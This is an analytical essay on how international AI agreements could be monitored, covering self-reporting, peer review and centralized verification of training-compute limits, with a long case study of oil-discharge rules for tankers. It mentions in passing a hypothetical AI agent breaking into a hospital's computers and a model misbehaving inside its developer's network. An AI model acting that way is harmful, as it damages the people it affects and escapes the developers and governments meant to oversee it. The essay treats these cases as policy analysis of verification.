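# Centralized monitoring and self-reporting in international agreements on AI

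## The information problem in an agreement on AI

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between states to limit, supervise or report on the AI systems that people in their territory build and use. As with treaties on pollution, trade or weapons, each party wants to know whether the others keep their promises. A compliance information system is the arrangement that supplies this knowledge. It determines who observes conduct, who reports on it, who checks the reports and who can read them. It is part of a regime, the rules and bodies through which states govern a single subject such as oil pollution or nuclear material. For AI, private companies hold most of the evidence, and a government that signs an agreement may be unable to vouch for what happens on its own territory.

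In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their presidents later agreed in person that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the public knows of this agreement from a remark the US Treasury Secretary made to a television channel, and no written statement from the talks contains it. A promise like this provides no text to check conduct against, so a worked example has to be invented.

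### A hypothetical limit on training runs

Suppose two rival states, A and B, sign a short agreement. Each will tell the other in advance about any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, and neither will permit a run above 10²⁷. In a training run, a developer produces an AI model by having thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over a large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute serves as a threshold because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the finished model, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

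In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers nearly the same case, an agreement between the United States and China to declare large runs beforehand, but with no ceiling. Under this agreement, both countries keep developing AI, and each gets enough warning that it isn't caught off guard.

The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that speed the job actually achieves, times the duration. For example, using round, made-up figures, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40 percent of that speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 29 days. So A would need to know how many such chips are in B's territory, where they are, and what they were used for throughout the year. It would also need to know whether several sites were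 working on one model, since a developer can spread a run over many data centers. A would need all this information early. Daley observes that if A learns of a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

B's government probably holds very little of this information. The chip maker knows what it sold and to whom, and the data center operator knows when the machines were busy. The frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, knows best what the machines were doing.

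A's difficulty is a case of what political scientists call uncertainty about behavior, meaning that parties cannot easily tell whether the others are complying. In *Information & International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) distinguish it from uncertainty about preferences (whether B wants to win a race or would welcome a slower one) and uncertainty about the state of the world (whether models above 10²⁶ operations are dangerous). Better monitoring of B does little to reduce uncertainty about the state of the world, because A could verify the exact size of every run and still have picked a useless threshold. The rational design school of political science conjectures that states hand more tasks to a single body as uncertainty about either behavior or the state of the world grows, but Koremenos and Raustiala consider uncertainty about behavior more relevant to the design of monitoring.

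### Self-reporting, peer review and independent monitoring

Under self-reporting, the regulated state or firm supplies the information about its own conduct. In the example, B sends A a list of its large runs. AI companies already publish self-reports called system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Self-reports let a party show that it means to comply, but Koremenos and Raustiala point out that the fear of states reporting inaccurately on themselves limits the use of such reports.

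*Peer Review*, Pagani's study of the practice at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines peer review as the "systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a State by ...". The declared aim is to help the reviewed state do better, so the method suits laws and policies. Officials from A could question officials from B about how B licenses its data centers, usually working from papers that a secretariat has prepared, but they would not count B's chips.

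Independent monitoring means that someone other than the regulated party gathers or tests the evidence. This can be an inspector, a non-governmental organization, an outside laboratory or a rival state using satellites. Monitoring is centralized when one body does it on behalf of all the parties. By contrast, a state that monitors with its own satellites may not share what it sees.

| Arrangement | Who observes | Who reports | Who checks | Who learns the result |
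|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The regulated party | The regulated party | Possibly nobody; sometimes a secretariat looks for missing or late reports | Whomever the rules name: a secretariat, the other parties or the public |
| Peer review | Mainly the reviewed government, with additions from a secretariat | The reviewed government and the secretariat | Other governments | The member governments, often the public too |
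| Independent monitoring | An outside person, body or instrument | The monitor | The monitor, against the party's own declaration where one exists | The monitor's principals: all the parties if it is centralized, one state if it is not |

The last column is easy to neglect, and it may be the hardest to fill in for AI. A monitor might look at chip inventories, network traffic and the training job itself to establish whether a run stayed under the threshold. Daley notes that the monitor could also learn how fast a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. B might accept a monitor that tells A only whether the run stayed under the threshold, but refuse one that gives A the logs.

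Real regimes mix these arrangements. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) separates detecting a violation from making it known, which different actors often do. In trade, an exporting firm notices that a foreign government is blocking its goods, and the firm's own government files the complaint. Daley's imagined AI regime also combines arrangements, so neither self-reporting nor independent monitoring fully describes it. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records of their own activity. A jointly governed secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access to a site when it finds a discrepancy.

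### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is a formal statement of what a party holds or does, made so that others can check it. It can be false because it states something untrue or because it leaves something out. For example, a traveler fills in a customs form that lists two bottles of wine in a suitcase. An officer opens the suitcase, finds two bottles and concludes that the form is correct, meaning that what the traveler declared is true. The officer does not yet know whether the form is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that belonged on it, because there might be a third bottle under the shirts or a second suitcase.

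The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In a 2013 report, the IAEA said it had both the right and the obligation to verify that states' declarations are correct and complete. Inspectors can check correctness by starting from what a state has declared, but to check completeness they must search for anything the state has not declared. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, completeness can never be verified effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state.

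*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also divides the problem into correctness and completeness. To check correctness, a verifier would confirm that a declared model was made the way its developer claims and has the properties that the rules require. To check completeness, the verifier would confirm that operators have accounted for all use of known data centers and that nobody has hidden a data center or a scattered collection of chips.

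The made-up figures from the training example show how precise B's accounts would have to be for A to confirm that they are complete. A run of 10²⁶ operations took 10,000 chips about 290 days, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. If B has a million such chips, they provide almost 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. One undeclared run at the threshold would use less than one percent of that total, so A could rule it out by arithmetic alone only if B's accounts balanced more closely than that. Cheating is harder for B than this because the unexplained hours would also have to fall on chips that can work together. But methods for spreading a run over distant sites are improving, so Scher and Thiergart think that monitors may have to watch even fairly small data centers.

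### What outsiders can see

An agreement on AI could cover more than training runs. Governments might want information on seven subjects: computing capacity, training runs, dangerous capabilities, the internal use of models, safeguards, incidents and the automation of AI research. Koremenos and Raustiala place information on a scale from what everyone can observe, through what the victims of a violation know, to what is secret. The seven subjects fall at quite different points on this scale.

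Computing capacity is the most visible part of AI development. Large data centers are buildings that need a lot of power, and their chips come from a narrow supply chain. Outsiders can therefore estimate a good deal without the owner's help, although a state that wanted to hide a site might succeed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

Training runs are much harder to observe from outside. An observer may see that a data center is drawing power without knowing why, since the same machines can serve customers, run permitted research or do intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings and similar outside measurements could distinguish these uses if the operator were a state trying to deceive. The developer's logs record the size and purpose of a job.

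Once a model is on sale, anyone with access can test it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help design a pathogen. Before release, only the developer and those it invites can do so. Even after release, public tests may miss some of these capabilities because the public version refuses requests that the unrestricted model inside the company would carry out. A government that receives test results from abroad also has to establish that the tested model is the one in use.

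Internal deployment, a company's use of its own models within the company, leaves almost no trace outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that outsiders learn about it only when companies choose to disclose it. Writers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Several include a model only if the developer keeps it exclusively for itself, while *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) includes any model that performs privileged tasks inside the laboratory, even if customers can also buy it. Under the narrower definition, a company could truthfully leave its most important in-house system off a declaration if it also sold that system to customers.

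Outsiders can test the safeguards that face customers, for instance by trying to talk a public chatbot into a forbidden answer. They cannot see how well a company protects a model's files against theft, who on the staff can switch the restrictions off, or whether anyone watches what the models do internally. They have only the company's description of those safeguards and nothing to check it against.

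Whether an incident is visible depends on whom it hurts. Dai asks whether a violation's effect is apparent and whether those affected can tell who caused it. If both are true, the victim is what she calls a low-cost monitor, someone who learns of the violation with hardly any extra effort. A firm whose servers an AI system has broken into may well notice the intrusion, but it may not know that an AI system did it, or whose system it was. If a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network and harms nobody else, no outside victim can report it.

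Automation of AI research is the share of model-building work that existing models do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats research on new systems as the most important activity that a company's internal AI could take over. Outsiders might guess the level of automation from the pace of new releases, but the direct evidence is work records and staff judgments, and the company itself has to decide how to measure it. Automation also matters to the hypothetical agreement because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. If automated research speeds up the discovery of such algorithms, a developer in B could overtake its rivals without crossing the threshold.

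### Two layers: states promise, companies know

Dai assumes, as is usually the case in treaty regimes, that a state that has signed knows more about its own compliance than the other parties do. That is a fair assumption for tariffs and nuclear tests, which governments carry out themselves, but it can fail for AI. States would make the commitment, as Daley says, while laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would carry out much of it, each with its own secrets and incentives. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that governments, like the public, generally lack basic information about what AI companies do with their models internally.

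B's declaration to A therefore depends on two reports, one from the developer to B's government about what it has trained and one from that government to A. The developer may understate a training run to avoid delay or protect a trade secret, or the government may receive an accurate account and pass on only part of it. A sees the same incomplete declaration in either case, but the remedies differ. If B's government does not know what was trained, it needs a law that requires companies to keep records and hand them over, and officials who can understand them. Such a law does little to help A if B's government is lying, because that government receives the records. A then needs evidence from someone B's government does not control.

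Governments lack some information about AI companies because they choose not to require it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* draws a comparison with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the American regulator before and during testing. Legislators could ask for something similar from AI companies. They might prefer not to, especially if their country's companies are ahead, because a government that never asks can sign an incomplete declaration in good faith. National law is also limited because a developer in B can rent chips in a third country, and Daley accepts that a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

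How much the inner layer matters depends on who runs AI development. Scher and Thiergart imagine a future in which governments play a major role in the largest projects, and they treat a well-resourced state as the likely cheater. A government would then know far more about its own side's training runs, so if B failed to report a run, A would find it harder to believe that B hadn't known about it.

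## Why states centralize monitoring, and when they do not

If states A and B limit their training runs, each could watch the other with its own satellites and analysts, or they could pay a common body to watch both. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, try to explain such choices. They assume that governments design institutions to further their own goals, so differences in design should follow from differences in the problems governments face. They look at five features: who belongs to the institution, which issues it covers, who controls its decisions, how flexible its rules are and how centralized its tasks are.

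Koremenos and colleagues call an institution centralized to the extent that a single body performs important tasks for all the members. These tasks include gathering facts, running negotiations and judging disputes as well as punishing violators, though scholars often use the word only for bodies that punish. An institution can centralize some tasks and not others. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, a central panel judges complaints, but the injured country carries out any retaliation.

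They call information collection the least intrusive form of centralization. Their example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which collects and publishes statistics on its members' international payments so that members don't have to compile figures on one another. A body that only collects information cannot give orders, and centralizing this task usually has little effect on who controls the institution. They rank it as less intrusive than judging and punishing, but B could still find a monitor that reads its developers' logs more intrusive than a ruling from a trade panel.

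### How noise undermines reciprocity

Koremenos and colleagues reason from a common framework to propose sixteen conjectures, which they do not formally derive. One of them, C1, is that centralization increases with uncertainty about behavior.

Two states that deal with each other repeatedly can keep an agreement without a central body through reciprocity, with each complying as long as the other does. This works only if each can tell what the other has done. Game theorists call the difficulty of observing others' actions clearly "noise." Noise lets some cheating go unnoticed and makes some honest conduct look like cheating.

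A hypothetical example shows how much damage noise can do. Suppose states A and B each choose every year whether to comply or secretly cheat. If both comply, each gets 3. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 5. If either detects a violation, cooperation ends for good, and each gets 1 a year from then on. Both states have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year.

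Let V be the value today of complying forever. It consists of this year's 3 plus the discounted value of being in the same position next year:

V = 3 + 0.9V, so V = 3 / 0.1 = 30

By the same reasoning, permanent breakdown is worth 1 / 0.1 = 10. Now suppose B considers cheating for one year, and A detects cheating with probability p. B gets 5 at once. Next year it is left with 10 if A has caught it and 30 if A has not:

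5 + 0.9 × [10p + 30(1 − p)] = 32 − 18p

B does at least as well by complying if 32 − 18p is no more than 30, which requires p to be at least 2/18, or about 11 percent. Cheating gains B 2 today but puts 20 at risk next year, which is worth 18 today. The threshold is the same if B plans to cheat every year.

Next, suppose that in 5 percent of years a state mistakes compliance for cheating. For example, A sees a data center in B running flat out on permitted work and takes it for a forbidden training run. Cooperation then ends although nobody has cheated. The value of complying falls:

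V = 3 + 0.9 × [0.95V + 0.05 × 10]

0.145V = 3.45, so V ≈ 23.8

The condition for B to comply becomes:

5 + 0.9 × [10p + 23.8(1 − p)] ≤ 23.8

26.4 − 12.4p ≤ 23.8, so p must be at least about 21 percent

So false alarms nearly double the detection rate the agreement needs. B has less to lose from a breakdown, since the gap between cooperation and breakdown has shrunk from 20 to 13.8. B also runs a 5 percent risk of breakdown even when it complies, so only the risk above 5 percent deters it from cheating.

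A central monitor could help an agreement hold by catching more cheats or by clearing states that are falsely accused. Suppose A's own satellites would detect cheating in 15 percent of years. That would be enough if there were no false alarms, but with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the required detection rate is 21 percent. Now suppose a central monitor investigates each accusation, clears the innocent in four out of five false alarms, and never clears a real cheat. The false-alarm rate drops to 1 percent, the value of complying rises to about 28.3, and the required detection rate falls to about 13 percent. The agreement now holds, even though the chance of catching a cheat is still 15 percent.

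Koremenos and colleagues argue that a central body can tell states whether a breach was intentional and deserves retaliation, or had a good excuse. It can also help other states recognize retaliation. Under WTO rules, a country needs central authorization before it retaliates, so other countries are unlikely to mistake its response for a new violation.

In the example, a single accusation ends cooperation forever, but states can be more forgiving. *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (Morrow 2001) describes an alternative in which states ignore small apparent violations and respond only to large ones. Because many violations then go unpunished, the punishments that do occur must be out of proportion to the offense to deter violations. States need a shared standard for what counts as large, but not a central body. This approach suits an agreement on AI less well if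 one undeclared training run could be enough to overtake a rival, because A then couldn't safely ignore a first offense.

### The law merchant

Reciprocity also works less well when the parties change. A medieval trader who cheated a stranger at a fair might never need to deal with him again, so the victim could not retaliate. Koremenos and colleagues take their remedy from Milgrom, North and Weingast's economic model of the "law merchant". In the model, a central figure records how traders have behaved, informs anyone considering a deal with them, settles disputes and awards damages. A trader who cheats one partner then has trouble finding another. The central figure does not need to use force, because the other traders punish cheats by refusing to trade with them.

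The equivalent for AI would be a register of whether states have kept their promises about training runs. A third country could consult it when deciding whether to sell chips to B, even if the two had never made an agreement.

The law merchant can only pass on what someone is able and willing to tell him, and Dai points out two reasons why states may report violations less readily than medieval traders did. A state may not feel the effects of a violation for a long time, whereas a trader knows during or soon after a deal whether his partner has cheated him. A government also may not want to speak for the people whom a violation has hurt, a problem that doesn't arise for a trader speaking for himself.

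### Three other reasons to centralize

Koremenos and colleagues expect centralization to increase with uncertainty about the state of the world (conjecture C2), as well as with uncertainty about behavior. States that don't understand a problem can gain by pooling their research, as they do in Antarctica. If nobody knows which AI models are dangerous, that is a reason to create a joint research institute. The institute could study models that developers volunteer, without needing to know what another state trained last year.

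Conjecture C3 is that centralization increases with the number of actors. Twenty states form 190 pairs, and it is wasteful for every pair to exchange reports and negotiate over them separately. A clearinghouse also lets the whole group respond to a violation that only one member noticed. The International Coffee Organization collected figures on each exporting country's shipments from the countries that imported them. In theory, a large group can cooperate without a central body, but its cooperation becomes fragile as soon as members are even slightly unsure what the others did.

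Conjecture C4 concerns enforcement, which Koremenos and colleagues define narrowly as the strength of the incentive to cheat. Two states can have this problem even when each sees everything the other does. In the example without false alarms, if secret cheating gave B a payoff of 10 instead of 5, the agreement would need a detection rate of about 39 percent. If the payoff were more than 21, even certain detection would not deter B, because the gain in the first year would exceed the 18 that B stood to lose. Better monitoring would then not help unless something changed the payoffs. States might give a third party the power to judge violations or to withhold benefits, as the World Bank can with loans.

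A central body can also work through national law. The OECD's 1998 convention against bribery relies on domestic legislation and courts, and a central inspection system checks that each state polices its own firms. Under an agreement on AI, states would likewise police their own firms, and a central body would check that they did.

### Sovereignty and the evidence for C1

Each conjecture is a claim about what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Koremenos and colleagues also expect centralization to remain low overall, because governments worry that international agencies will waste money and expand their authority. So C1 implies that when uncertainty is high, there will be more central monitoring than if the parties could see each other better, but not that there will always be an inspectorate. A single treaty with weak monitoring can't refute C1.

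A state's willingness to admit inspectors from a body like the IAEA also gives the other parties information about its goals before the inspectors have reported anything, as Koremenos and colleagues observe in a footnote. A state that plans to cheat has more to fear from inspection. Refusal would be harder to interpret in AI, though, because a state might be hiding a violation or protecting its companies' trade secrets. According to Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, states often withhold evidence of others' violations for fear of exposing their sources, and an international body that can keep the evidence confidential may get them to share it.

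The evidence for C1 is favorable but limited. Of the eight case studies in the 2001 volume that introduced the conjectures, three addressed C1, as Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal report in the volume's conclusion, *Rational Design*. Two supported it, one on arbitration between private firms and the other Morrow's study of prisoners of war. The third, on civil aviation, went against it with qualifications, because governments dealt with uncertainty by keeping tight control over decisions. In Morrow's case, a country at war can't see how the enemy treats its captured soldiers, so the treaties have neutral states visit the camps, and the Red Cross does much of the same work. But Morrow found that the neutrality of whoever collects the information matters more than whether one body collects it. He bases his support for C1 mainly on the fact that states negotiate and ratify the standards centrally,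 while enforcement is left to the warring parties. This only loosely supports a claim about monitoring. He found no support for C4. Koremenos and colleagues also conclude that more centralization is not always better, and that many problems that scholars had attributed to weak enforcement were really problems of uncertainty.

### Whose interest, and who can see

C1 does not explain why governments give most environmental treaty bodies little money and even less authority when they are often unsure whether others are overfishing or polluting. Dai explains this by asking two questions.

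The first question is whether governments share the interests of the people whom a violation hurts. If the victims are other states, as in most security treaties, they do. If the victims are firms or people abroad, their governments usually protect them unless a more important domestic interest conflicts. If the victims are the violating state's own citizens, as in human rights agreements, that state does not represent them. The second question is whether the victims can easily see both the harm and its source. Together the answers give four arrangements.

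| | Victims can see the harm and its source | Victims cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share the victims' interest | Victims detect violations and their governments raise them (trade) | The treaty organization monitors (IMF lending, nuclear weapons) |
| Governments do not share it, or only partly | Victims detect violations and non-governmental organizations (NGOs) publicize them (human rights) | NGOs do most of the monitoring (many environmental treaties) |

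The treaty organization does the monitoring only when governments want to know whether others are complying and nobody else can tell them at low cost. A secret weapons program does no noticeable harm until there is a test. Governments that lend through the IMF want to know whether a borrower has kept its promises on spending and credit, but they wouldn't notice the effects of a domestic credit expansion from abroad. Central monitoring is expensive, and every state would like the others to pay for it. Dai finds that this problem is easiest to overcome when a few states have so much at stake that they would pay the full cost themselves.

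In trade, governments hear about violations from their own exporters, but not every violation is reported or pursued. A firm first decides whether the damage justifies the cost of gathering evidence and lobbying, given that success may also benefit its competitors. The government then decides whether the case is worth pursuing.

Victims of human rights abuses know what happened to them and who did it, but they have difficulty getting that information past a government that would rather suppress it. The UN Human Rights Committee found Japan's first report, in 1980, too vague and general. When Japan was about to submit its second report in 1987, twelve Japanese NGOs obtained copies and published counter-reports.

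Under many environmental treaties, governments want protection from their neighbors' pollution but also want to spare their own industries the cost of complying. The victims of a violation may not notice the harm, as with damage to the ozone layer, or may not know who caused it, as with a shrinking stock of fish. NGOs expose some violations, as when Greenpeace caught Russia dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But they choose which cases to pursue, and they often care more about political effect than about a complete account of who complies.

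Dai therefore warns against copying the inspections in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties into other agreements, unless governments' interests would sustain inspections there and inspections would be the efficient way to get the information. People frustrated with weak environmental treaties sometimes recommend such copying. Dai's theory explains which arrangements states are likely to set up and keep, and she does not claim that these arrangements find the most violations.

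Inferring governments' interests from the monitoring they have set up would make the theory circular. Applying the theory to AI, where little monitoring exists yet, requires first asking who would be hurt and what their governments would lose by protecting them.

### Incentive and capacity to report

Mitchell argues in his 1998 article *Sources of Transparency* that the people who supply information need both an incentive to report and the capacity to do so. In Dai's IMF case, some groups have only one of the two. Banks and state-owned firms in a borrowing country may see that their government is breaking its promises, but they suffer under the promised austerity and have no wish to expose the breach. Citizens who want lower military spending would gladly report that their government is overspending on the army, but they usually don't have the figures.

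A 1992 survey by the UN Secretary-General, cited by Dai, found that nearly all of the 164 parties to the major human rights conventions were behind on at least one report. American auditors found that only 13 of 57 parties to seven environmental treaties had filed any report in 1990. These totals don't show how many governments were unable to report and how many were unwilling. Money and training help a government that lacks staff, but when a government has something to hide, the regime needs someone who can contradict its reports. At the International Labour Organization, representatives of workers and employers sit beside governments on the reviewing committee, and the organization has received more than 80 percent of the reports due in every year outside the Second World War. Dai thinks the presence of these outsiders also discourages governments from misreporting.

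Reporting can also inform the reporter. *Transparency for governance* (Mitchell, 2011) distinguishes policies that inform the public about an actor's behavior from policies that inform the actor about its own behavior. An AI developer that has to report how much of its research its models perform must first find a way to measure it, and its managers might learn something from the result.

### What to expect for hidden AI development

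Suppose B permits a forbidden training run in a data center that A doesn't know about. Uncertainty about behavior is high, so under C1 we would expect more central monitoring here than in an agreement about conduct that everyone can see, such as the terms on which companies sell their models. The temptation to cheat may also be large. Scher and Thiergart consider states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. Under C4, a large temptation is a reason to create a body that can judge violations and impose penalties, since in the numerical example even perfect monitoring was useless when the temptation was large enough. C3 matters little with only two parties, but it would matter more if other countries with many chips joined.

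Dai's two questions put hidden development in the same category as nuclear weapons, where a treaty organization does the monitoring. The victim of B's hidden run is another state, A, which has a strong reason to want the information because, as Baker and colleagues note, a state that holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. A can't feel the harm as it happens and may not find the site. With two rivals, though, Dai's reasoning also allows each to watch the other directly. She expects states to pool the work as their number grows, because that is cheaper.

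A state may want to monitor others without wanting a monitoring system, because the system would monitor it too. Dai makes this point about human rights, where a vote for inspectors abroad is also a vote for inspectors at home. A state with a large lead in AI might decide that it has more to lose from being watched than to gain from watching, and a state that is behind might decide the opposite. Each could change its mind as its position in the race changes.

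The two theories make different predictions when the harm would be domestic. Suppose a developer in B runs an unsafe model inside the company, and the people most at risk live nearby. The model's behavior is as hard to observe as a secret training run, so C1 would again predict central monitoring. But B's government may value the developer's success more than its neighbors' safety, and foreign governments may not think the matter worth a dispute. Dai's theory would then predict thin official reports, with NGOs doing most of the monitoring. A strong international inspectorate for purely domestic risks of this kind would be evidence against her theory, while one limited to risks that cross borders would support it.

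### What to expect for visible AI incidents

Suppose a developer in B operates an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers in A. The hospital notices that its systems have failed. If it can also trace the intrusion to the developer, it is a low-cost monitor, and A's government has good reason to take its side. By Dai's reasoning, information should then pass from the injured party to its own government and on to an international forum, as it does in trade, without a central body having to look for the harm.

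A central body could still help after A has seen the harm, because A has to judge whether the intrusion was an accident, negligence by the company or an attack that B's government ordered. If A mistakes an accident for an attack and abandons the agreement, it has made the false-alarm error from the numerical example. C1 therefore gives a reason to centralize the investigation of incidents even where it gives little reason to centralize their detection. By C3, the case for a clearinghouse grows with the number of victims. Ten hospitals in ten countries may each hold one trace of the same model and recognize it only when someone puts the traces together.

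If the hospital can't trace the intrusion, the incident falls on the right-hand side of Dai's table. A's government still wants the information but can't easily get it from the victim, so central monitoring becomes attractive again. Developers' records of what their agents do might then be more useful than victims' reports.

If the hospital is in B, its own government may side with the developer. Publicizing the incident would then be left to the hospital or to NGOs willing to take it up. The hospital might also keep quiet, since it could lose patients from the publicity while a warning would benefit only others. A register that depended on victims and their governments would therefore miss incidents for reasons that have little to do with their severity.

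## Oil discharges from tankers: reports, patrols and equipment checks

People who find oil on a beach can see the harm but usually can't tell which ship caused it, so they are not what Dai calls low-cost monitors. Governments with large shipping industries have had little interest in helping them. The treaty on this pollution limits what crews release at sea and also prescribes equipment that ships must carry. Compliance with the equipment rule was far better, although tanker owners had fought it.

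### Why tankers discharged oil

After delivering its cargo, a tanker takes on seawater as ballast to stay stable on the return trip. Until the 1950s, crews pumped this water into some of the empty cargo tanks and washed out the others with seawater. Oil left in the tanks mixed with the water, and captains discharged the mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates the residue at about 0.4 percent of the cargo. Tankers discharged a million tons or more of oil this way each year, twice as much as accidents spilled but only about a quarter of the oil entering the sea from all sources.

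Dumping was the cheapest way to get rid of the residue. Recovering the oil cost more than it was worth to the people who would have had to do it, and others suffered the pollution. Crude oil can float a long way, so a discharge far out at sea may still kill seabirds or foul a beach. Scientists disagreed about whether the discharges did lasting damage to fish and other marine life. According to Mitchell, regulation progressed slowly because the countries that wanted clean coasts had little ability to regulate the shipping industry, while the countries with the ships had little interest in doing so.

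The main treaty is the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL). Its rules on oil took effect on 2 October 1983 and replaced a 1954 convention among the states that had joined MARPOL, according to the treaty history in Slov-Lex (2025), a Slovak legal database. Parties send their reports to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

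### Three limits and an equipment rule

In the version Mitchell describes, MARPOL sets three limits on discharges. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, a tanker may release only "clean ballast," which leaves no visible trace of oil on the water. Farther out, it may release up to 60 liters of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. States have since halved the 60-liter limit to 30 liters per nautical mile, according to a US rule in the Federal Register.

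For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the residue is about 400 tons and the limit for the voyage is 6.7 tons, so the crew has to keep more than 98 percent of the residue on board. The limit of 60 liters a mile would achieve much less alone. If a liter of crude weighs 0.87 kilograms, 400 tons is about 460,000 liters, and a tanker could release all of it at that rate over about 7,700 miles. It would reach the voyage limit in about 128 miles. Mitchell thinks that full compliance with these limits would have ended nearly all oil pollution from tankers.

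The equipment rule covers two technologies. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so the water never touches oil. Crude oil washing uses oil from the cargo instead of seawater to clean the cargo tanks, which leaves less residue. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and those built later needed both.

If the 100,000-ton tanker dumps all 400 tons, or lacks the required equipment, different people could notice and act. The most important distinction is between the flag state, where the owner has registered the ship, and the coastal states it passes or port states it visits.

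| Rule | Who could detect a breach | What they would look for | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ballast near the coast | Air and naval patrols | Oil visible on the water | Courts of the state that detected it |
| 60 liters per mile | Air and naval patrols | The rate at which oil leaves the ship | Courts of the flag state |
| 1/15,000 of capacity per voyage | Inspectors in oil-exporting states | Clean tanks on a ship arriving to load | Courts of the detecting state or the flag state |
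| Equipment | Inspectors in any port, or during construction | Missing tanks or washing equipment | The detecting state, by prosecution or by holding the ship |

The limit on oil released per mile is especially hard to check from the air. Ireland's Sea Pollution (Prevention of Oil Pollution) Regulations 2007 define the rate as the liters of oil released per hour divided by the ship's speed in knots at the same instant. At 15 knots, a tanker reaches the limit when it releases 900 liters of oil an hour. A pilot can photograph a slick and estimate the ship's speed, but it is much harder to establish how fast oil is flowing out with the discharged water. Even with good evidence, the coastal state had to rely on the flag state to prosecute, and the flag state might prefer to protect its shipping industry.

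Breaches of the limit for the voyage leave better evidence, because a ship that arrives with clean tanks must have put 400 tons of residue somewhere. Mitchell considers it safe to assume that the captain dumped it. The crew could have delivered it to a reception facility on shore, which the treaty text reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission allows, but an inspector could ask for proof of delivery. A bigger problem is that officials at the loading port have little motive to inspect. They are well placed to see the clean tanks, but the oil may have come ashore thousands of miles away, and their country wants the tanker to load and leave.

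### Mitchell's comparison

Comparing two treaties rarely shows why states or firms comply with one of them, because the treaties usually differ in members, subject and date. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) avoids much of this problem by comparing two rules within one regime. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and Mitchell judged that both gave the industry a strong economic incentive to cheat. He found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rule and attributed the difference to how the regime checked and enforced each rule.

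Mitchell's explanation is that the equipment rule made violations easier to see, since an inspector in any port could check whether a tanker had separate ballast tanks. It also made penalties stronger and more credible, because a port that found a violation could hold the ship without waiting for the flag state. The owner would lose money at once, since an idle tanker earns nothing. The rule also cost governments less to enforce because it built on existing arrangements.

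The equipment rule, which required segregated ballast tanks, prevented violations, while the discharge limits could only deter them. Under the discharge limits, a captain decides on every ballast voyage whether to dump the residue. If a tanker makes ten such voyages a year for 20 years, its captains have 200 chances to cheat, most of them far from any witness. The owner decides only once, during construction, whether to install segregated tanks, and inspectors can check the result for as long as the ship sails.

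The industry's preferences would have led to the wrong prediction. Mitchell reports that oil companies and independent shipping companies generally supported the discharge limits, and that oil companies had helped propose them to replace earlier rules they thought impossible to obey. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rule. The segregated tanks it required cost $5 million per tanker and added $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The objectors gave way largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which would have cost even more.

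By these figures, obeying the discharge limits could save money, so their poor record looks strange. Part of the reason may be that the savings and the work fell to different people. The oil companies liked the limit for the voyage because they owned the cargo and wanted independent tanker owners to stop dumping oil overboard. A tanker owner carrying someone else's oil had less reason to save it.

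### Other differences between the two rules

Mitchell's design rules out explanations that depend on the country or the period, but the two rules differed in more than visibility. The equipment rule bound owners, who made one large investment, while the discharge limits bound operators, who made many small decisions. Mitchell reasonably treats the smaller number of opportunities to cheat as part of his explanation, but his comparison can't separate its effect from that of visibility. A rule that is easy to check but gives people a new chance to cheat every week might work less well than the equipment rule did.

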